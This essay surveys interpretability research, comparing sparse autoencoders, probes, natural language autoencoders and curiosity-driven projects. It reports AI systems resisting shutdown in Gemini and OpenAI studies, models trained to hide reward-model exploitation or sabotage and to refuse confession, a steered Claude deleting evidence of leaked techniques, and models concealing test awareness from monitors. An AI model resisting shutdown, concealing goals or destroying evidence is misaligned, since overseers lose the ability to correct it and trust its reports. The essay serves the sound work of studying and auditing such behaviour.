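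This critique supports part of each side's case. Méloux and colleagues favor judging explanations by whether they help people predict and control a network, and they note that researchers using a behavioral benchmark are at least testing a question with a definite answer. But a comparison with random networks is a control experiment, not a downstream task, and curious researchers can run one without choosing a practical goal. The critique also applies to probes, the simple method that beat the autoencoders. A probe that detects harmful prompts is useful even if it would work on a random network, but researchers need the control to claim that the probe reveals what the model has learned.

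### What exposed the problem

The Google DeepMind team thinks it learned things from testing sparse autoencoders on tasks that it had not learned from internal metrics. The team says that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, it learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could make any activation interpretable, and that it learned much more once it tried tasks. It thinks it would otherwise have struggled to reach its present view with any confidence. The harmful-intent results and the comparison of eight designs both support this account.

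Defenders of exploration can reply that the misleading guide was a metric, and that Anthropic had caught a similar error by inspecting features. The original penalty grows with an entry's strength, so it pushes down the strength of entries that ought to be active. Anthropic's researchers tried replacing each strength in the penalty with its hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which rises quickly and then levels off at 1. Strong entries are then penalized hardly more than moderate ones, and the penalty comes closer to a simple count of active entries. Olah and Jermyn report that this change looked good on summary statistics until the team inspected the features.

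Smith and colleagues describe a weakness shared by penalties based on a count of active entries. Such a penalty depends only on how many entries are active on average, so it can be the same for a dictionary whose entries are all rarely active and for one in which a few are active on a large share of words while the rest are active even less. The frequently active entries often seem uninterpretable, which you can discover by looking at them, without any downstream task.

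Inspection had also revealed some problems with sparse autoencoders in general. Smith and colleagues point out that anyone can type a sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary entries, and see that the active entries don't give a clear explanation. The entries also show far more structure than chance would produce. Inspection couldn't show how much the flaws mattered, so a researcher who saw them could still reasonably expect the dictionaries to beat a simple probe, as this team did.

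The tanh episode is therefore good evidence against relying on error and sparsity, but it doesn't show that inspection can replace tasks. The living-room entry suggests how the two work together. Its label seemed right when checked against English text, so nobody would have had a reason to look closer without the test on French. The French score showed that something was wrong, and a closer look at the entry explained what.

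These results count most against the part of Gao's program that relies on internal metrics for feedback. Gao led the work on one of the eight designs, the one that keeps a fixed number of entries active. He could answer that error at a given sparsity was a weak metric and that the field needs stricter ones, such as how well a feature's activity can be predicted from its explanation alone. That metric would probably have caught the problem with the living-room label if the test included French. But researchers still have reason to check each new metric against something outside it before they spend a year improving their scores on it.

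### Whether the tasks were fair

Marks accepts that tasks are useful but objects to the ones researchers chose. He argues that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe that used a few of those concepts might not generalize much better than an ordinary probe. He thinks the harmful-intent experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He finds that hypothesis interesting, but says it isn't about sparse autoencoders and sees no strong reason to expect it to be true.

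A commenter on the probing study made the same point in more detail. All the probes read one layer of the model, which may not represent the relevant concept directly. An ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues from that layer, but a probe limited to a few entries can't. A complicated concept may also need more entries than the limit allows. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

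Nanda replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so a promising method should do well at it. He would have been satisfied if the autoencoders had come close, but he took the gap as a sign that they hadn't found the right concepts. The experiment was only one reason he changed his mind, he said. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge had also failed, the autoencoders had many known flaws, and most of their successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. If they were as good as people hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

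Marks's objection is a strong reason not to judge autoencoders by any single probing result. It does less to explain the results on steering, a use that autoencoders' supporters had chosen to demonstrate. It also doesn't defend interpretability as a whole. Marks says that when a method from outside interpretability performs better, people should conclude that interpretability is needed less often than they thought, and the ordinary probes here are such a method under his definition. He adds that anyone who wanted autoencoders to produce a complete and accurate list of features should change their view substantially. He had expected only a rough tool for grouping activations.

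He thinks it is fairer to let people use their understanding of the entries, for example by removing those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this on three of the tasks where the data had changed, using a language model in place of a human. The model ranked eight entries by relevance, and they kept only the best. This raised the score on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost on unfamiliar data, largely because good entries, such as the one for living rooms, also failed on that data.

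Another commenter suggested using the entries to predict what the model will do next, instead of predicting human labels for harmful intent. For example, they could be used to predict whether the model will refuse a request when it has read only part of it. The model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the human one, and an autoencoder that had found the model's concept would then lose to a probe trained directly on the human labels. If the entries did badly at predicting the model's behavior, this mismatch could not explain the result.

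## Whether tasks reward shallow methods

Sparse autoencoders performed worse than shallow methods such as probes in these tests, but someone who wants deep understanding could blame the tests.

One objection to task-grounded interpretability is that a task score depends only on the result, so a method that explains nothing can score as well as one that explains everything, usually with less effort. Researchers who keep whatever scores best will gradually drop the deeper methods, and they may regret it if the shallow ones stop working on more capable models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 blog post by Yogesh, describes this drift. Yogesh imagines one scoreboard for understanding and another for improving a chosen metric, and worries that the metric becomes the only progress anyone recognizes. Working with a model's internals also takes effort that the competing baselines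 don't require.

The drift toward shallow methods is a real risk, but it matters only if their success is misleading. Sometimes a simple method wins because the task is easy in a way the real problem won't be. For example, a model that writes down its plan to deceive people is easy to catch, but a future model might not write it down. In other cases a simple method is enough, just as you can find out that a car is out of gas without understanding combustion. Researchers can tell these cases apart by making the task harder in the way they expect future models to be harder and checking whether the simple method still wins.

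### A lie detector that catches only admissions

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. Google DeepMind warns that this applies to its own proxy tasks, and gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions.

Choosing detectors by benchmark score can favor a shallow method. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 lies, and in 950 of them the model first writes something like "I should lie now". Detector A flags such admissions and catches 950 lies. Detector B uses a more general signal and catches 80% of lies of every kind, or 800 here. Researchers who choose by score will choose A. If a later model deceives people strategically and never writes an admission, A will catch none of its lies, while B will still catch 80%. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the benchmark scores are accurate, because A's higher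 score depends on admissions that the later model doesn't write.

Goodhart's law isn't an argument for deep methods in particular. Detector B could be a simple probe, and internal metrics such as reconstruction error have the same weakness. The argument for depth also needs the claim that a correct explanation of how a model lies would cover both kinds of lie, which is plausible but has to be shown case by case.

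### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a study of shutdown resistance, is the clearest case of a shallow method succeeding. The researchers put Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simulated computer terminal and told it to request math problems one at a time, then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a message that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model allowed the shutdown, it could never submit its answers.

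The team counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately. A model that looked through some files before obeying counted as non-compliant. This is stricter than the measure used by Palisade, which first reported the behavior and counted only successful sabotage. The team ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
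| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. The team therefore diagnosed confused priorities and tested this diagnosis in the third version. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs.

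Some of the improvement from 84% may have come from another change in the new prompt, which also told the model to keep requesting problems. That instruction was added because the model had sometimes stopped without running any command, apparently treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. In 89% of the non-compliant runs of the second version, the model also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, so its behavior may reveal little about how it would act in a situation it treated as real.

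The researchers don't seem to have needed a deep method to answer their question, which was whether this setup was good evidence of a survival drive. They concluded that it wasn't, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

A commenter thought the investigation had asked the wrong question. In the commenter's view, the model had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, and the clearer prompt only overrode that reasoning. The commenter argued that this kind of reasoning could make a more capable AI dangerous, and wanted to measure how strong it is, because developers can't write a prompt against every harmful action that might help a model reach its goals. Another commenter replied that the results required only a desire to finish one assigned task, not a general tendency toward self-preservation. The first commenter saw no real difference, since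 a model could get from one to the other just by thinking harder.

Google DeepMind's experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that an instruction can override competing influences on the model's behavior, but not by what margin. A study of the model's internals might measure that margin, though nobody has yet shown that it can.

The simple explanation also doesn't predict which instructions will work. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes increasingly clear prompts, the strongest of which said that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the prompts DeepMind had written. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier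 LLMs* (2026) reports over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which small changes to the prompt had large effects. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally set rules. Developers can fix a case of resistance after they see it, but they would need a better theory to know in advance that a prompt will work.

### How much of the hidden-goal game was a search?

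The model that put chocolate in every recipe came from an auditing game, in which one team builds a model with a known problem and other people try to find the problem. Marks and colleagues ran the game in 2025 with four human teams. They first trained the model on fabricated documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, and then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting the reward models' known errors.

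Google DeepMind recommends this kind of game as a proxy task but notes that the auditors received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents. It says some solutions therefore "amounted to a fancy semantic search", a search by topic instead of exact words. An auditor who searches such a dataset for "reward model" can read the answer. Developers do have their own training data, but a goal that emerges by accident may not be described in any document.

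Later experiments suggest that search mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent won the game 13% of the time, and the success rate rose to 42% when researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning, but the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fabricated documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the data.

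Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at the task depended crucially on access to the training data, though nobody has measured what fraction of that success came from searching. The internal tool therefore benefited from the same shortcut as the external one. This weakens the usual complaint that shallow methods rely on shortcuts and interpretability does not.

In the original game, one method that worked without using the model's internals was to have the model continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about reward-model biases. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B and trained it harder not to confess, after which the same method revealed almost nothing.

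Sheshadri and colleagues did find one promising feature, in an autoencoder not trained on the fabricated documents. It was active when the model recommended movies for no reason, added needless decimal places or showed some of its other odd behaviors, and also when the model processed text about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama it was active on chemistry and other technical text. They ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognized what the feature meant. Some shallow methods failed once the behaviors were better concealed, which supports the defenders, but no deeper method has yet been shown to succeed in their place.

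### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, come closer to such a win. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. If *h* is the activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

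‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report what share of the variation in the activations the reconstruction captures, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The two models reach about 0.3 or 0.4 after first training on summaries written by Claude. Training on the reconstruction error then raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising, an example of Goodhart's law applied to an internal metric. With the summaries, the descriptions stayed readable, though the writing got worse as training went on.

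The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user early on as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples.

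Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the hidden-goal game with an NLA and a sparse autoencoder trained only on generic text. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data, which the researchers hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions of a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder didn't reliably help because it had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them.

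Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the fabricated documents, still did well with the shortcut of searching alone, and the NLA gave them no benefit. They even did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those agents mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected misalignment to originate.

Two of the researchers' choices helped the NLA. First, they applied it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular habits but not what connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. That seems fair, but it means the score partly reflects their judgment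 of what should count.

### Descriptions that may be invented

The most serious charge against NLAs is that the verbalizer can make things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input, and the rate didn't fall with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighboring words.

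People can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way. The researchers concede that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh concludes that NLAs don't provide understanding, because nobody can trace an explanation to a part of the activation, and that they may also fail as a safety tool, because they could invent the thoughts that people want to monitor.

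The criticism about understanding seems right, because an NLA can suggest what a model represents at some moment but not how the model computes its answer. That makes it a shallow method, but it still takes a lot of compute. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens.

The criticism about safety is only partly right, because researchers can test the descriptions by intervening. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalized, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and applied it at a single point in the prompt. The model then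 gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description reflected something the model was using. A similar edit, meant to make the model rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked only about half the time.

In the hidden-goal result, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model it was describing, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. It might have recalled the study instead of reading it from the activation. Its failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, since a verbalizer that was only reciting what it knew should have been able to do so at any layer. The distinction may not matter to an auditor, because the clue is useful either way, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to claim that the activation contained the thought.

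### Whether reading the reasoning will last

Reading a model's written reasoning was enough in the shutdown study, but this works only while models write down the considerations that drive their behavior. OpenAI said in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning less reliable for detecting problems, in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's results for a different model support the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized it was being tested. They checked 50 words from each response and counted the response if the NLA's description of any of them indicated this. They found such signs in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and those were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

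Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed as it should. It rose when they steered the model toward thinking it was in a test, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. They consider the measurement useful for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how strongly the model believes anything. The NLA and the written reasoning can each miss awareness that the other reveals. On an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA showed less awareness of the test than the written reasoning did, probably because the 50 words often missed the place where the model mentioned it.

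This is the best support so far for the claim that the success of shallow methods may not last. But it counts against only one shallow method. A probe doesn't need the model to write anything down, and the NLA that found the unwritten suspicion is also a shallow method. The evidence supports looking inside models more than it supports explaining them fully.

Google DeepMind expects a harder version of the problem, in which models reason in vectors instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important but is too unsure what they will look like to study them productively now. When a problem has only very poor proxy tasks, as this one does, the team usually advises waiting for more capable models. Waiting saves effort on bad proxies, but it is risky if the necessary methods take years to develop. That risk gives defenders of deeper research a good reason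 to want some work that no present task would justify.

### Harder tasks with known answers

A natural reply is to build better tasks. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's auditing methods could catch models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two harmless models. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior, so the result is only weak evidence that the methods would catch models that do.

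In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with a hidden behavior such as favoring a country or opposing AI regulation. The models covered every combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of teaching the behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. The researchers ran every test 16 times and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

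With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the usual conversation format. Tools that used the target's internals did worse overall. Steering the target toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit.

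The results depended heavily on how the researchers had taught the behavior. For targets that had learned it from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best external tool reached 86.6%. For targets that had learned from examples of the behavior, internal tools made almost no difference and external tools helped only modestly. Most of the external tools' benefit on these targets disappeared with the stronger training against confession.

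So both kinds of tool failed on the harder targets. This doesn't support the claim that internal methods work where external ones fail, but it also gives no reason to think simple methods will be enough. The partial success of the internal tools may be an artifact of how the models were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that simple interpretability techniques can recover the training material of some models taught from documents, and a real hidden goal might not leave such a trace.

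The benchmark measures the agent's skill as well as the tool's quality. When the agent had to write its own openings for plain-text continuation, it did no better than with conversation alone. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise, or didn't turn into a correct guess. Most of the internal tools worked from 50 generic prompts, which might never trigger a behavior that appears only in special situations. In the NLA experiment, by contrast, the agent could provoke an odd response and then examine it. A better investigator might therefore change how the tools rank.

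This problem has no complete solution. Researchers know the right answer only when they have planted the behavior themselves, and a planted behavior may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. Varying the training method, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, at least shows which conclusions depend on that method.

Google DeepMind also advises researchers to keep trying to break the proxy, by asking how the task could diverge from what they care about and by testing their methods on different data. Researchers can also add handicaps that imitate future conditions. For example, to prepare for a model whose outputs are too sophisticated for people to judge, they could avoid reading the present model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. In the hidden-goal game, taking away the training data was an equivalent handicap, and it showed how much the earlier success had depended on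 search. But Google DeepMind has no general procedure for detecting that a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal, so researchers can test only for the differences they think of.

### Training the interpreter

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI research lab Transluce, proposes to use the pressure of a task instead of resisting it. He would train AI assistants on a very large number of problems that they can solve only by learning about another network's internal structure, such as predicting what will happen when someone alters the network or finding the neurons whose removal turns a behavior off. As researchers add data and computing power, the assistants should understand the network better, even if no person could understand it.

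People still need to get that understanding out. In an early version, one part of the system compresses the network's activations into a short list of concepts, and another part predicts the network's behavior from the list alone. The researchers then train the system to answer questions. It can use only the list to answer, so people can inspect what its answers were based on. Steinhardt also suggests rewarding assistants for making claims that people can test, or for how well people do with the assistants' help.

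If this works, it answers the complaint about shallow methods, because the assistant that understood the most would score highest. But that requires a task with no shortcuts. An assistant might predict most alterations from surface patterns in its training data and fail on an unusual one. Rewarding it for helping people could also favor explanations that are persuasive but wrong.

Existing systems have some of these weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations and found that simple changes in wording shifted their scores by up to 10%. One of these systems confidently gave a made-up, irrelevant reason involving memorable brand names when asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks. The researchers used a minimal training method on one narrow dataset, so a larger effort might do much better. A good test would be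 to train an assistant on some kinds of changes to a network and see whether it can predict the effects of a kind not included in its training.

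## What curiosity-driven projects have produced, and how many the field should run

Steinhardt's plan depends on finding a good task before the research starts, but several of the best-known interpretability results since 2025 began without one. Jack Lindsey worked on four of them at Anthropic, where he leads a team of five. According to Google DeepMind, the team starts with an interesting question or an odd behavior and tries anything that might explain it, such as inspecting features, training probes, steering the model, or writing the first words of its answer. The team looks for a task only afterward, and sometimes doesn't find a suitable one.

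### Steering Claude away from suspicion

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested the model on 100 "honeypot" prompts, which tempt a model to do something unethical, often for its own benefit. Sonnet 4.5 never acted unethically, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behavior might not carry over to real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an experiment in which researchers steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. According to Google DeepMind, the researchers simply wondered what would happen. They collected fourteen directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were steering vectors made from pairs of prompts,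 such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model against one direction at a time.

Every direction made the model mention testing less often, and some also made it misbehave. The most effective produced misbehavior on 8–9% of the prompts, and most of the others on 0–5%. In one scenario, the model deleted files showing that it had shared its company's proprietary techniques with students. When the researchers steered against ten random features at the same strength, the model never misbehaved, so strong steering alone doesn't explain the result.

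The vectors might still have caused the misbehavior directly. Suppose one of them combines "this is a test" with "behave ethically". Steering against it would weaken both, and a model that behaves well in real use would misbehave in the experiment. Anthropic can't rule this out, but considers it less likely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behavior. But a model that learned to behave especially well in tests might still represent the two ideas together. Anthropic also suggests that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat. The steered model deleted the files without reasoning aloud about the deletion, whereas unsteered models usually do reason aloud when they misbehave in these scenarios.

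The misbehavior rate was a useful result but would have been a bad target. Researchers who chose vectors by how much misbehavior they caused would tend to find vectors that cause misbehavior, whether or not those vectors had anything to do with tests. Suppressing the model's remarks about testing was a safer target, but Google DeepMind notes that many vectors eliminated these remarks without leading to blackmail. The researchers had to keep experimenting to understand the difference. This illustrates why Lindsey is wary of tasks during a project.

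Anthropic immediately used the finding in its pre-release assessment of Sonnet 4.5. It concluded that recognizing tests explained only part of the model's good behavior. Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypot prompts. On 50 prompts testing for research sabotage, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. Steering had no effect on misbehavior in a test involving financial crimes.

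Google DeepMind says the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite the effort put into sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called the method "incredibly stupid" and the result really impactful. The system card at least supports the claim that the simple vectors were competitive. In longer, automated audits, one autoencoder feature and one prompt-pair vector each increased several kinds of concerning behavior. But Anthropic didn't match the strengths of the two kinds of vector, so the results can't rank them exactly. The autoencoders also helped show where to look. Anthropic chose four of the ten features because they had become more active on misalignment tests during training.

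### What is the Assistant?

Lindsey's project pursued the question "What is the Assistant?" for a month or two without a crisp goal. The question led to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 characters, including consultants, bards and ghosts. They averaged each model's activations for each character, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the direction with the largest differences corresponded to how closely a character resembled the helpful assistant that developers train a chat model to be. Each model's ordinary persona was almost at one end of this direction.

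Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation for the ordinary persona minus the average for the other characters. They tracked models' positions on this axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, although the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52.

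At this point, they could test a practical use for the axis. They prevented the activations from moving too far from the Assistant by applying this rule at several layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The rule changes the activation only if its position on the axis, ⟨h, v⟩, is below τ, in which case it adds just enough of *v* to bring it up to τ. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, the rule reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in two models, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability. The figure is probably a little optimistic because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the best.

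Lu and colleagues tested the rule in experiments, not in a product, and a developer would also want to know whether it works better than more training or a better system prompt. Still, the rule is a concrete proposal, and the researchers found it by pursuing a question with no obvious connection to jailbreaks. Google DeepMind thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for a task. That is plausible, since someone who started with jailbreaks might have looked for a "harmfulness" direction and never compared bards with consultants. The published paper presents the Assistant direction as something one might have suspected from earlier work on character traits, which makes the project look more orderly than it was, so published papers are poor evidence of how indirectly researchers reached a discovery.

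### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a range of small problems. They wanted to know, for example, how it writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then choose a word that rhymed. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

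The task in this project was to predict what an intervention would do, which is enough to qualify under Google DeepMind's broad definition. The finding has mostly been useful to other interpretability researchers, who have used planned rhymes to test newer methods. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change "rabbit" to "mouse". The finding also matters for monitoring, because it shows that a model can prepare what it will write several words in advance. The same study found that Claude's explanation of how it adds two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer. Both findings are reasons not to rely entirely on what a model writes about its own thinking.

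### Concepts a model is ready to mention

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with global workspace theory from neuroscience. The theory holds that specialized systems in the brain do most of their work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of these systems can use. The researchers wanted to know whether anything in a language model plays a similar role. They took no position on whether models have experiences.

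People can usually report what they are conscious of, so the researchers looked for representations that a model could put into words. They measured how a small change in the activations *h* at one word would change the final layer's activations at that word and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens reads an activation by multiplying it by *J* and applying the model's usual last step, which scores every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words name concepts that could readily appear in the model's output, even if they never do. *J* is averaged across texts because an activation might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text.

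Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes two of the experiments. In one, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed 9 and then 7. In the other, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations as it read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using these representations, it still chatted normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

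The researchers then looked for practical uses. In a model trained to score well with biased reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", and in one trained to write malicious code it showed "secretly" and "trick". They also invented a training method in which they taught a model what to say if interrupted and asked to reflect on its ethical principles. The model's behavior improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from its activations mostly reversed the improvement. The theory predicted this result, because it implies that what a model is ready to say also affects how it reasons silently.

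Nanda's separate assessment in the commentary is informative because he is the best-known advocate of judging interpretability by tasks. He reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, and is convinced that models have a kind of working memory. In one experiment that helped persuade him, changing the planned rhyme led the model to write "the morning light" instead of "the coming fight". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had apparently worked backward from the ending.

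He is more cautious about the lens, which he expects to be about as useful as sparse autoencoders. He thinks it will be good at suggesting explanations for a model's behavior but less good at confirming them, with many false positives. He also thinks other theories could have inspired the new training method, so the method's success isn't strong evidence for this one.

Nanda also objects to the paper's experiments on evaluation awareness, in which the researchers removed concepts such as "fake" and found misbehavior the model had otherwise concealed. He argues that removing the concept may just stop the model from writing the word, and whether it writes the word affects what it does next. He still expects some of the effect to be real, because the original model never blackmailed anyone even when it didn't mention a test. Despite these doubts, he wants to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini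 models, which would give the finding a user outside Anthropic.

### What later audits used, and what led nowhere

Anthropic has kept looking inside its models before release. Its *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* includes another investigation of evaluation awareness, and, according to hugobowne's summary in *Section 4b*, the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains analyses of the model's internals. This is good evidence that developers have a use for interpretability in audits, but weaker evidence that the discoveries change decisions, since a company can report an analysis and still release the model as planned. When Potts published *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* in August 2025, he still had no convincing safety success to cite. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 a month later comes much closer, because interpretability researchers partly repaired the ordinary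 test after it had stopped being informative.

We can't estimate from these successes how often exploration succeeds. All four involve the same researcher, and Google DeepMind considers that researcher's team unusually successful at exploratory projects. People also rarely publish projects that fail. Nanda said in his talk that most things researchers could do are not fruitful.

One of Nanda's own projects is an exception to the silence about failures, though it dates from 2023 and aimed at detailed reverse engineering. He and his colleagues tried to work out how a 2.8-billion-parameter model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They found roughly where this happens but couldn't explain how the neurons do it, and they published the attempt anyway. The work wasn't entirely wasted, since Nanda drew on research into factual recall to explain why the Jacobian lens works. When a model reads "Michael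 Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else before it is clear which fact will be needed, so it makes sense to store these facts in a form that many later steps can use.

Google DeepMind's study of training transcripts had a more mixed result. The team found some evaluation awareness in Gemini 3 Pro and some strange expressions of frustration, including "My trust in reality is fading". The model's safety report includes a brief discussion of the work. The study was much less productive until the team set tentative goals, so a loose task seems to have helped the exploration here, the opposite of what happened with the Assistant.

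### Can other teams work like Lindsey's?

Google DeepMind would relax its rules for Lindsey's team because the team is good at judging which puzzling results are worth pursuing and has early access to new models and proprietary data, such as training transcripts. This access makes the team likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Google DeepMind doubts that many other researchers have these advantages.

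Early access clearly mattered for Sonnet 4.5, which recognized tests far more often than earlier models had. But early access can't explain the Assistant result, because Lu and colleagues used models that anyone can download, including one from 2024. The Jacobian lens doesn't need exceptional resources, since Nanda found it seemed to work well with ten short texts instead of a thousand. Researchers outside the big companies therefore have more room to explore than this explanation suggests, at least in models with open weights.

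Taste is harder to evaluate because people usually infer it from success. A fairer test would be to have researchers write down which of their early leads they expect to work out, then check these predictions a year later. If Lindsey's team predicted much better than others, that would be a good reason to give its members more freedom, but not necessarily to give everyone else more.

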